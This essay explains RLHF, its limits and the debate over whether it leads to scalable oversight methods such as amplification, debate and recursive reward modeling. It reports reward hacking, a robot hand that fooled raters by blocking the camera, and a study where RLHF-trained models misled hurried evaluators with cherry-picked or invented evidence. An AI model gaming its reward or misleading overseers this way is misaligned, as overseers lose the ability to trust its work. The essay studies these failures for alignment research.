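# The case for RLHF research as a stepping stone to scalable oversight

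## How RLHF works and where it runs out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work with modern deep learning, on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI later used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into a system that follows instructions, and then to train ChatGPT.

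Several of the people who developed RLHF did not expect it to be enough. It works only as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one, and they expected AI systems to take on work that people could no longer judge. They defended the research anyway, on two grounds. The first was that the methods meant to solve that problem build on RLHF, so somebody had to get RLHF working first. The second was that RLHF would have arrived without safety researchers, only later or in another form. These claims are slightly in tension, because if others were bound to build RLHF, the safety researchers mostly made it arrive sooner.

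### The training procedure

RLHF starts from a language model already trained to predict text from the web. Such a model can reproduce many facts but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about gambling legislation, plant-breeding treaties and the calendar for 2009.

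Before RLHF proper, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to imitate chosen example answers, with no reward signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3. The team hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the model on their example answers to about 13,000 prompts.

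The fine-tuned model first produces several answers to the same prompt, and a person ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeler four to nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Comparing answers is easier to get right than grading them. In the 2017 work, people were much more consistent when choosing between two clips than when scoring one.

Next comes the reward model, the model that learns to predict these choices. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. Its training rests on an old statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

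P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

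Suppose the task is to summarize a long email, and the reward model currently gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(0.8), or 69%. If the rater picks A, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, and training widens the gap. At a gap of 2.0, the prediction would be 88% and the loss 0.13. If the rater picks B instead, the loss is 1.17, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient more than twice as large (0.69 against 0.31). Scores are meaningful only relative to each other, because adding five points to both would leave the prediction and the loss unchanged.

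This loss includes only the rater's choice, not the rater's reasons or any independent fact about which summary was accurate.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels.

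That is convenient, and also dangerous, because the reward model is only an approximation. It has learned from a limited set of texts, and a model that trains hard enough against it will find outputs that it overrates. This is reward hacking: scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task well. The standard defense is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

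maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the model it started as. E stands for the average over prompts and answers. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for answers have moved, and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the same thing for a single answer:

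R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

In the email example with β at 0.1, summary A scores 1.2, and training has made it 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The penalty is 0.1 times the logarithm of 20, or about 0.3, which leaves 0.9. Training has also produced a strange summary made of stock phrases, which the reward model happens to score 2.0. The starting model would almost never have written it, and it is now a million times as likely. Its penalty is 0.1 times 13.8, which leaves 0.62, so the sensible summary still scores higher. With β at 0.01, the stock phrases would score higher, at 1.86 against 1.17.

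According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Developers can also repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and training a new reward model on those comparisons.

Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

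### The 2017 experiments

Before RLHF was applied to language models, Christiano and colleagues used it on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. A person watched two clips of the system's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. The reward model learned from those choices with the same kind of loss, using the sum of its scores over each clip. Meanwhile, the system kept training against the latest version of the reward model.

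With 700 human comparisons, the system performed nearly as well on the robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of them and did better than the standard method on Enduro, a driving game where raters gave credit for partial progress toward passing other cars. On Qbert, it never got past the first level.

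In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to backflip and land upright repeatedly without a handwritten formula for the movement. It learned from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula themselves, but they judged the flip it produced much less elegant (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

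Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work on training machines from human ratings. Their contribution was to make it cheap. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying a person to score every moment would be too expensive. The reward model makes this unnecessary by generalizing from a few human judgments. For the backflip, the human rater spent under an hour, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and Christiano and colleagues put the saving at roughly a factor of a thousand. For an Atari game, they estimated about $36 of labor at the US minimum wage, against $25 of computing. With the two costs that close, there is little to gain from reducing the human share further.

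The time each judgment takes matters even more for hard tasks than for backflips. A rater can compare two short clips in three to five seconds, but comparing two legal briefs takes hours. Any method that relies on slow, careful judgments has to work with few of them, and the 2017 result was evidence that training on few judgments was practical.

Although the feedback took little effort to give, people had to keep providing it throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless, identical volleys.

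### When the rater cannot check the work

The same project had a different kind of failure. A robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the system learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object instead. The evaluators approved because this looked like a grasp on video. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a milder problem with text. Labelers on a summarization task preferred sentences copied wholesale from the original, so the models learned to copy. In both cases the researchers could see the problem once they looked, and could do something about it.

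Now take a task where looking does not help. A company asks a model for a payment system of 50,000 lines, and a rater has an afternoon to choose between two versions. One has clear comments, tidy structure and a demonstration that runs, plus a flaw that loses money when two transfers arrive in the same instant. The other has no such flaw but looks clumsier. The rater picks the first. The loss function then does exactly what it should: it raises the score of programs like the first one, and reinforcement learning makes them more common. The model has earned its reward for looking right. (A proposal for monetary policy would be worse, since even its results might not settle whether it was a good one.)

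In this case, the reward model accurately predicts what the rater would say, but the rater is wrong. The drift penalty addresses a different problem, in which the reward model mispredicts what the rater would say. More comparisons also help with that problem, but here, ten times as many from the same raters would only train the reward model to reproduce their mistake more precisely.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, built a small version of this situation. They trained models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, then gave people ten minutes to judge each program and three to judge each answer. In a pilot study, programmers had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, people's approval rate for programs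 rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct programs barely changed. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and the code had become harder to read.

On the passages, the reward came from models fitted to human judgments, as in ordinary RLHF. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

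The deadlines explain much of this result. People without a time limit can answer these questions, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. The models were also small, at 7 billion parameters, and are now several generations old. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism, but not how often it operates in current systems with careful raters. Still, more time would not fully solve the problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. It lists people's inability to evaluate difficult work, and the ease of misleading them, as fundamental limits, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF.

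Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgment with an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a software test. Lambert counts it among the main areas of innovation in training today. It works very well where a reliable check exists. But a test suite can still miss a flaw in a payment system, and some subjects, such as monetary policy, have no test suite.

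Another option, AI feedback (also called RLAIF), replaces the human judgments in RLHF with a model's. These are far cheaper to collect, and a model may notice things that a tired rater would miss. But people still have to check whether the model judges correctly, and on the hardest tasks they face the same difficulty as when they judge the outputs themselves.

Scalable oversight is the general name for methods of judging an AI's work when the work is too hard for people to judge unaided. The idea is to improve the overseer, meaning whoever or whatever supplies the judgments used in training, so that it can keep up with the systems it judges. Three proposals matter most here:

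- Iterated amplification trains a model to match a person who answers hard questions by splitting them up among copies of the current model, and then repeats the process with the new model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one criticizes the other's answer, before a weaker judge whose verdict sets the reward.
- Recursive reward modeling, the subject of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), is repeated RLHF in which models trained at one stage help people judge outputs at the next.

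All three had been proposed before OpenAI had a finished RLHF system for language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) presented that system as a step toward them, on the grounds that all three require people and models to communicate, and that people communicate complex ideas in language. But communicating in language doesn't require RLHF, since a model that has only learned to imitate good answers can also hold a conversation.

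## What the developers said RLHF was for

Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper, has given the fullest defense of the early work. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he explained why he had worked on RLHF there from 2017 to 2020 and replied to people in AI safety who thought the work had done harm. He was defending his own record, and some of the events were more than five years old, so his account needs checking against what he and his colleagues wrote at the time.

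### Christiano's account

Christiano dated his basic view to 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, perhaps with AI help, and to train the system to take actions they rated highly. He also expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, and perhaps prove totally unworkable, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could get away with behaving badly, then do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. He didn't know whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society. But even if they did become fatal, many proposed fixes still relied on learning from expensive judgments of a system's actions.

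According to Christiano, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, never considered these difficulties. They thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they had no interest in how it might fail later. More sophisticated methods also learn from expensive judgments, so nobody could build those either. Christiano wrote that he worked on RLHF "to try to facilitate and motivate work on fixes."

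When Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered a project with synthetic feedback, in which a program would stand in for the human rater. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people would make a more compelling demonstration, and the experiments with simulated robots and Atari games followed. In mid-2017 Christiano also built a language prototype with his colleague Alec Radford. It used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network than the transformers behind today's chatbots, and the results did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language version of RLHF in the first half of 2018 and to have a first prototype of amplification with language models around the end of that year, but both took longer.

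Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 with a similar plan to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate. Irving was more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important domain, and in 2018 he started the larger team that finished OpenAI's first RLHF system for language a year later. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. After the 2020 work on summaries, some of the team began applying the results to products. The team also began work on simple settings where people needed AI systems to solve subtasks for them.

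### His reasons, and what would count against them

Christiano gave several reasons for the work, and each could be wrong without the others being wrong.

Christiano's most direct argument is that the later methods share technical parts with RLHF, above all learning a reward from an expensive overseer. He thought debate and recursive reward modeling were plausible ways to align systems somewhat beyond human level, and that both build directly on RLHF. Anyone can check this claim by looking at how the methods work. It would be wrong if they worked just as well with supervised fine-tuning, or with an off-the-shelf model as the judge and no reward model trained on human comparisons. Christiano allowed for something like this in the discussion under his account. He said his team had considered at the time that models might eventually predict human judgments so well that nobody would need to collect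 new ones.

Christiano also thought people would learn more about how RLHF would eventually fail by building and studying it than by arguing on paper, and that the safety community was taking weak arguments too seriously. In his view, a lot of earlier alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed a prohibitive amount of human feedback, so finding out whether it did would show researchers what to work on.

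The summarization projects give examples of such evidence. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labelers preferred the model's mostly copied summaries of Reddit posts to summaries written by people 96% of the time. This rate was implausibly high, and the researchers concluded that the labelers were judging something other than the intended quality, possibly because checking for copying is quick. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models, each under more pressure than the last to score well on the same reward model. As the pressure increased, labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

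*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already listed reward hacking among five practical research problems. The experiment added a measurement of how much training it takes before the problem sets in. This reason for doing RLHF research would not hold if people had already predicted, in equal detail, every failure it uncovered, or if we could learn nothing from those failures about more capable systems.

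Christiano also saw RLHF as a way to interest researchers in the problems it would leave unsolved. He argued that this is hard to do when nobody has built RLHF or seen those problems, and harder still while researchers have plenty of ordinary misbehavior to fix. The use of real raters in 2017 fits this motive. Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments with both human and synthetic feedback, and on most of the Atari games human feedback worked about as well as synthetic feedback or slightly worse. Synthetic feedback alone would have demonstrated much of the method but impressed fewer people. The persuasion argument fails if researchers took up the harder problems for other reasons, or if they saw RLHF working and concluded that alignment was under control.

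Christiano's remaining reason was that researchers would gain engineering experience by putting a theoretical idea into practice. He expected the lessons to carry over even to very different methods. He disagreed about this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment who, according to Christiano, often dismissed plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano answered that some of those plans were not much more complex than RLHF in which AI assistants help the raters, and that a team can build complicated things in small steps.

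OpenAI's two summarization projects were one such step. In the 2019 project, people judged outputs continuously while the model trained. A bug in any part broke the whole process, and the reward model might learn from a careless labeler's answers before the team spotted the problem. When picking the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the hired labelers only about 40%. Guessing would give 25%. A coding mistake once flipped the sign of the reward while the model kept writing fluent text. Because the instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

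For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues collected judgments in large batches, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). These figures come from choices between two summaries, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the gap between labelers and researchers had closed. Any oversight method that relies on people requires this kind of knowledge about how to work with labelers. Product teams need it too, though, and the safety team's practice was less valuable if product teams would have learned the same things just as soon.

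### Cotra's three reasons

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a shorter defense in 2022. She had just argued that training powerful AI with human feedback alone would probably lead to an AI takeover, and a reader asked why safety-minded people worked on RLHF at all. She replied that many of them, certainly including Christiano, agreed with her about the danger but had worked on RLHF anyway for three reasons.

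One of these overlaps with Christiano's. Developers need human feedback working pretty well before they can test strategies such as debate and recursive reward modeling, which tend to build on it. She added a third example, training models to be interpretable. A version of those methods that worked without RLHF would be evidence against this claim and against Christiano's claim about shared parts.

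She also thought that human feedback was better than fully automated rewards, with which a developer could train a system to predict text, win games and prove theorems, then wait for it to become smart enough to be helpful in general. So it seemed good to her to move the culture of AI labs toward human feedback. Labs did adopt RLHF, but they have since also taken up verifiable rewards, which are automated. Developers evidently go back to automatic checks where they have them, which limits how far the culture can have shifted, though it doesn't make automated rewards any better for tasks that no program can check.

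Her last reason was that human feedback provides a realistic baseline. Suppose a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly after pretraining alone, 78% after ordinary RLHF, and 80% after training with debate. Without the RLHF figure, debate would seem to add 30 points rather than two. The argument weakens if developers would in practice use something other than RLHF, because that method would then be the right baseline. The comparison also requires only that somebody has built RLHF, whether or not it was a safety researcher.

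In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT made RLHF famous, Cotra thought that people focused on safety shouldn't spend much more time refining basic human feedback, for instance by getting it to work with fewer comparisons. She pointed instead to OpenAI's work on models that write critiques, which she called a step toward debate.

### What they wrote at the time

Christiano's early post *Efficient feedback* is the best check on his memory. It probably dates from 2015, the year he later gave for his first post on the subject. He last edited the index page of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* in February 2016. At the time, he used "AI control" to mean what people now usually call alignment.

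The post begins with a system that answers questions and learns from people's scores. The scores apply only to the answers this system gives, so people have to provide new ones whenever the system is replaced or its answers change. Christiano proposed training an evaluator to predict people's scores and using it to train the system, with both learning in parallel. He wasn't sure whether the evaluator should produce absolute scores or compare answers, but he noted that comparisons would keep working as the system improved. This proposal, made about two years before the 2017 paper, outlines RLHF, including the reward model.

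He gave two reasons for making human feedback cheaper. It would make approaches with a lot of human involvement more viable, and he thought more human involvement was generally better for control. It would also let people study scalable approaches right away, because the expense of feedback was already holding up experiments. He wrote that if existing techniques were good enough, it would be better just to apply them, but he didn't think they were. So he had written down the "facilitate" half of his later explanation early on. The "motivate" half was less explicit, appearing in his hope that efficient feedback would help connect existing AI research with research on AI control.

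The public statements from 2017 are vaguer about what would come next. Christiano and colleagues hoped that powerful systems could eventually serve complex human values instead of simple goals, but their paper mentioned neither amplification nor debate, so someone who read only that paper could take RLHF for the whole plan. The two companies' announcements, however, placed the work within safety research. OpenAI called such techniques a step toward safe AI systems and described the project as representative of its safety team's work. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, from June 2017, presented it as a way to address one of the field's central questions, how people can tell a system what they want it to do and what they don't.

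The connection became explicit in 2018. Five of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper also worked on at least one of the papers that set out amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, the paper on recursive reward modeling, includes RLHF in its design. It divides the alignment problem into two parts, one of which is learning a reward function from a user's feedback.

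RLHF's link to amplification is looser. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hard-coded program replaced the human, and the model learned by imitating answers. The experiments therefore involved no RLHF, which shows that researchers could start work on amplification without it. But the researchers listed these choices as simplifications. They suspected that in many important applications they would learn a reward function from the judgments of a person working with copies of the model, then train the model to maximize it. They also noted that realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model to predict what the person would do. This fits Christiano's recollection that he wanted RLHF working on language models first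 and amplification soon after.

In an interview the same year, Christiano split amplification into two problems. The first is how to train an AI when its overseer is smarter than it is. The second is whether a person helped by several copies of the current AI makes a good overseer. RLHF is an attempt to solve only the first problem.

The motives described in the language-model papers were mixed. The 2019 team thought RLHF mattered for capability as well as safety. They argued that supervised training alone does not correct the mistakes that arise when a model generates its own text, and that the goal of a conversation is difficult to define without the human participant. For safety, they had the three oversight methods in mind but doubted that language models were ready for them in full generality. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that longer-term concerns about misalignment had motivated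 their methods "in part". They were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, and suggested training models to help people evaluate it, citing the amplification paper. They also had nearer-term aims, such as giving developers an alternative to crude measures of success that lead recommendation systems to promote clickbait.

These documents are good evidence of intent. Christiano had written down much of the stepping-stone rationale before he joined OpenAI, so he did not invent it after ChatGPT succeeded, and his colleagues repeated it in papers whose main results had little to do with it. But we can't tell from them how much safety weighed against the wish for a more useful language model, because researchers with both motives can truthfully write both down. The documents also can't establish that RLHF was necessary for the later methods or brought them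 any closer. Whether debate needs a trained reward model, for example, depends on how debate works.

### Leaving RLHF to product teams

Even someone who accepts the stated motives can think the work was a poor use of safety researchers' time. A participant in an online discussion in 2022 argued, roughly, that AI companies will train with human feedback anyway, because their products would embarrass them otherwise, and that people worry about AI because they think this won't be enough. Since there are few safety researchers, in this view, they should leave RLHF to product teams and spend their own time anticipating how it will fall short, for instance by teaching a model to do whatever wins approval. The participant said they were trying the argument out, but it is a serious one, and Christiano's own view that others would have developed RLHF sooner or later supports it.

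His main reply was that it is hard to work productively on the more difficult problems before someone has implemented the basic solution. This is partly the point about persuasion and partly a practical matter. To watch a model mislead its overseer, researchers need a model trained to please one, not a model trained only to predict web text. With RLHF they can set this up on purpose, by training with a weak overseer and then having a stronger one check the results. The experiment by Wen and colleagues has this design, with hurried evaluators as the weak overseer and known answers as the stronger check.

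Christiano also argued that RLHF removes uninteresting failures. Before RLHF, companies deployed models that often weren't trying to do what the user wanted. He expected the failures that remained after RLHF to come from raters' mistakes and from rare, high-stakes situations, and he wanted research to focus on those. Another participant disagreed with almost all of this, arguing that InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3 but no more aligned, and that companies now had an easy way to train away visible problems without fixing their causes. If that is right, RLHF makes some failures harder to find. Christiano replied in 2023 that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with a deliberately weak overseer, when they want the failures to be visible.

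The reply about order is right that somebody had to build RLHF before anyone could study a model trained with it, but it doesn't follow that safety researchers had to build it. Wen and colleagues published seven years after the first paper, when RLHF was already standard practice. If product teams had built it by then, safety researchers could have waited and run more experiments like the toy tests of amplification in the meantime. Christiano called a version of this objection the most compelling argument against his work's impact, since the follow-up methods turned out to need much larger models than he had expected. His reply supports the value of starting earlier, which depends on the lead time.

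Christiano and the participant who raised the objection also disagreed about how much weak systems can teach us. The participant thought that failures in very powerful systems would be different in kind. If a present-day chatbot deceives customers about a product, developers can train it to stop, and it will probably become more honest. A system that understood its situation and had its own goals might instead learn to hide its intentions better. Christiano expected the two cases to have a lot in common. He wanted researchers to put weak systems in situations where they would gain by turning on a weak overseer, study several examples, and generalize from them. If the objector is right, much of the evidence that RLHF made available is worth less than Christiano hoped, no matter who developed RLHF.

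Christiano defended only some research on RLHF. He rejected the vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and thought each project needed its own argument that it would help with an important failure. He was keen on work that gets correct answers from models when people can't easily judge the answers and no other feedback exists. He was also keen on preventing failures too rare or too harmful to learn from by trial and error, and on cases where a model seems to have information it doesn't report. In 2022 he said that he usually tried to discourage people from working on reducing the human data RLHF needs, because this would predictably improve as models did. *Efficient feedback* had been entirely about that problem seven years earlier.

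## Which parts of RLHF the later methods require

RLHF has three parts: human judgments, a reward model and reinforcement learning. A later method could use all three or only one. If it uses only the judgments, it depends little on RLHF, since people were labeling training data long before 2017.

We can compare the three proposals by giving them the same job. Suppose an AI system writes a 300-page engineering report concluding that an old dam is safe for another 30 years, and an official has one afternoon to accept or reject it. The stability calculation on page 212 uses the strength of dry soil, but according to page 40, the ground is waterlogged every spring. If the calculation used the strength of waterlogged soil, the dam would fail the safety standard. Page 212 looks fine on its own, and an official who reaches it has probably forgotten page 40.

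### Iterated amplification

With amplification, the official doesn't have to read the whole report. In the 2018 amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues have a person H work with several copies of the current model X, a combination they write as Amplify^H(X). The official asks one copy which calculations support the conclusion, another what soil strength each calculation uses, and another whether the report gives other values for the same soil. Each copy may be able to answer its smaller question from a few pages. The official combines the answers and finds the conflict between pages 40 and 212.

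Training runs four processes at the same time:

1. The person answers questions with the help of X, while the system records every subquestion and answer.
2. Another model, H′, learns from these records to predict what the person would ask or conclude next.
3. H′ takes the person's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X learns by imitation to give those final answers directly.

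At the start X answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone. X first learns to answer the questions that a person can answer unaided. It can then help the person slightly more, so their combined answers improve, and X learns to give those answers next. If this keeps working, X comes to approximate a huge team of copies of the person without going through the team's steps. It might eventually judge the dam report in a single step.

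This design needs people to demonstrate how to split a question and combine the answers, but it has no reward model and no reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, people specify a goal by showing how to break up a task, "rather than by providing labeled data or a reward function." H′ resembles a reward model in one respect, because it learns from a limited number of expensive human decisions and then stands in for the person many times.

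The paper's experiments tested whether this saves labor, with a hard-coded program in the person's role. In one task, the model was given a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to find where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. To follow 37 steps, the program gets the model's answer for the first 18, then for the next 18, and looks up the last step, so it never has to work out a long chain itself. Training used the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times on each of the five tasks, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers for the same tasks. Amplification learned almost as quickly as supervised learning, although it used about twice as much computation per question.

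So learning to split a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it. But the researchers chose problems that split cleanly, and they acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can do the same with messy real questions. Accuracy also fell slightly with each level of splitting, because a right answer at one level needs several right answers from the level below. If the verdict on the dam depends on five subanswers, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 90%.

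Amplification can also use rewards, and its inventors expected it to in many important applications. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes an imitative version, in which the model learns to imitate the answers a person gives when working with copies of the model, from an approval-based version, in which it tries to give answers they will approve of. The difference is easy to miss. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) described the goal as finding the answer that the amplified overseer would rate highest. In the comments, Wei Dai asked why anyone would want that answer in the imitation case, where the model should say what the amplified overseer would say.

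Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, so a model may learn more per example from approval than from imitation, and it can find arguments that no person would have thought of. But training on approval also rewards the model for fooling the person, as Hubinger points out. A model trained to imitate our official would report the conflict over the soil if the official and the copies had found it. A model trained to win approval might find the conflict even if they had missed it, or might write a more persuasive defense of page 212. Adding the RLHF parts to amplification therefore brings back some of the problems amplification was meant to fix.

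### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems with a human judge. Both systems see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which system said the most true and useful things.

In the dam example, one debater says the report is sound. The other says it isn't, because page 212 assumes dry soil. The first replies that the site is dry, and the second quotes page 40. The official judging the debate has now read two pages instead of 300. The debaters can show the judge small pieces of a document, but they must not be able to fake them. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and training debaters to win will make them honest.

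Training debaters takes reinforcement learning. Copies of a model debate each other, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, except that a judge decides who wins instead of the rules of the game. Humans give verdicts on debates instead of rating reports.

To save human time, Irving and colleagues borrowed the reward model from the 2017 RLHF work. They suggested training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. They expected this model to need less data than the debaters because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. If training takes 100,000 debates and a person needs 15 minutes to judge each, human judging would take 25,000 hours. If 2,000 human verdicts are enough to train the predictor, that falls to 500 hours. The rules of debate don't require the predictor, but at this scale, training debaters without it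 or some other substitute for the person would be impractical. An existing language model can also act as the judge, which is a form of AI feedback.

People can also run debates without training any debaters, by asking two copies of a chatbot to argue or by arguing themselves. In the 2018 paper's own experiment, a search algorithm rather than trained debaters chose which pixels of an image to reveal, and the judge was an image classifier rather than a human. These setups need no RLHF and can show whether arguments help a weak judge. However, they don't change the debaters, whereas the proposal was to make AI systems honest by training them to win debates.

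Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, and they compare the two. In amplification, a model learns to ask subquestions by copying people, which works badly when the right subquestion is too hard for a person to find. If an official never thinks to ask about the seasons, a model that copies the official will not learn to ask about them either. In debate, a debater wins by finding page 40, so training rewards it for looking there even if the official would not have thought to. Amplification can get the same benefit by training the part that asks questions to expose inconsistencies in the answers. It then has an adversary, as debate does, and no longer relies on imitation alone. Debaters can also learn partly by imitating statements written by people. Choosing between amplification and debate therefore does not settle whether to train with imitation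 or rewards.

### Recursive reward modeling

Recursive reward modeling begins with ordinary RLHF on work that people can judge. For the dam, that work might be listing every soil measurement in a chapter or finding tables with conflicting figures. This training produces an assistant, A₁.

In the next round, the official compares complete dam reports with A₁'s help. A₁ lists the soil values with their page numbers, and the official sees that pages 40 and 212 conflict. These better-informed comparisons train a new reward model, which trains A₂ to write dam reports. A₂ might help people judge something bigger, such as a repair plan for every dam in the country. In general, A₍k−1₎ helps the user evaluate A₍k₎. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of an agent that runs experiments and writes papers about them. In that example, another agent helps the user by checking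 whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper describes them accurately.

The procedure assumes that evaluating work is easier than doing it. This fails for bare yes-or-no answers, because checking the answer "safe" takes as much work as assessing the dam. The assumption is plausible when the user also demands an explanation, since checking a calculation is usually easier than devising it. The help must also cover everything that matters. If nobody checks the seasons, A₂ can treat them in whatever way earns the most reward. Mistakes by A₁ may also lead to bigger mistakes by A₂, a problem the paper leaves open.

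Recursive reward modeling requires RLHF because every round uses human judgments, a reward model and reinforcement learning. This is the clearest case for those who defend RLHF research as a stepping stone, but the dependence is true by definition. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" describes the method as a kind of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling where other versions use supervised learning or imitation. Replacing reward modeling with either would still leave a form of amplification.

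The paper's argument for rewards over imitation is that even a perfect imitator can only be as good as whoever it imitates. This objection is weaker for amplification, because the model imitates a person whose helpers become more capable, so the target keeps improving. The paper also says that imitation might produce useful research assistants for other alignment work, and calls it a possible "stepping stone", the role that RLHF's defenders claim for RLHF.

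| Method, as proposed in 2018 | What people provide | Model of people's decisions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Subquestions and combined answers | Predicts the person's next step; gives no reward | None in the experiments; an option for later |
| Debate | Verdicts on debates | Reward model, to save judging time | Trains the debaters |
| Recursive reward modeling | Feedback on outputs, with AI help | Reward model in every round | In every round |

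### How necessary RLHF has to be

The claim that RLHF was a necessary base could mean that the later methods logically require it. In that sense, the claim is true of recursive reward modeling but false of debate and amplification. Training debaters to win requires a verdict to use as the reward, but the verdict can come from a person, a reward model or some other judge. Amplification requires a way to learn from an overseer whose time is limited, and imitation is enough for that.

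It could also mean that, in practice, nobody could have built the later methods with the models of the time without building RLHF first. In 2018 Irving and colleagues thought that dialogue systems were still far below human level, so they planned their first experiments around images. Nobody could simply ask a language model to argue about a dam or to judge the argument. A team that wanted to train language models to debate would have had to collect verdicts from people, probably train a model to predict them, and get reinforcement learning to work on a language model without degrading its prose. Those steps amount to building an RLHF system, to which the team would then have added an opponent.

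The practical claim is much weaker for amplification. The 2018 experiments had already shown a way to start with imitation, and a team could have tried the same with language models and human demonstrations. Model size was also an obstacle, as Christiano later conceded, and a working RLHF system didn't remove it. RLHF could therefore be necessary in 2019 without being enough to make debate work.

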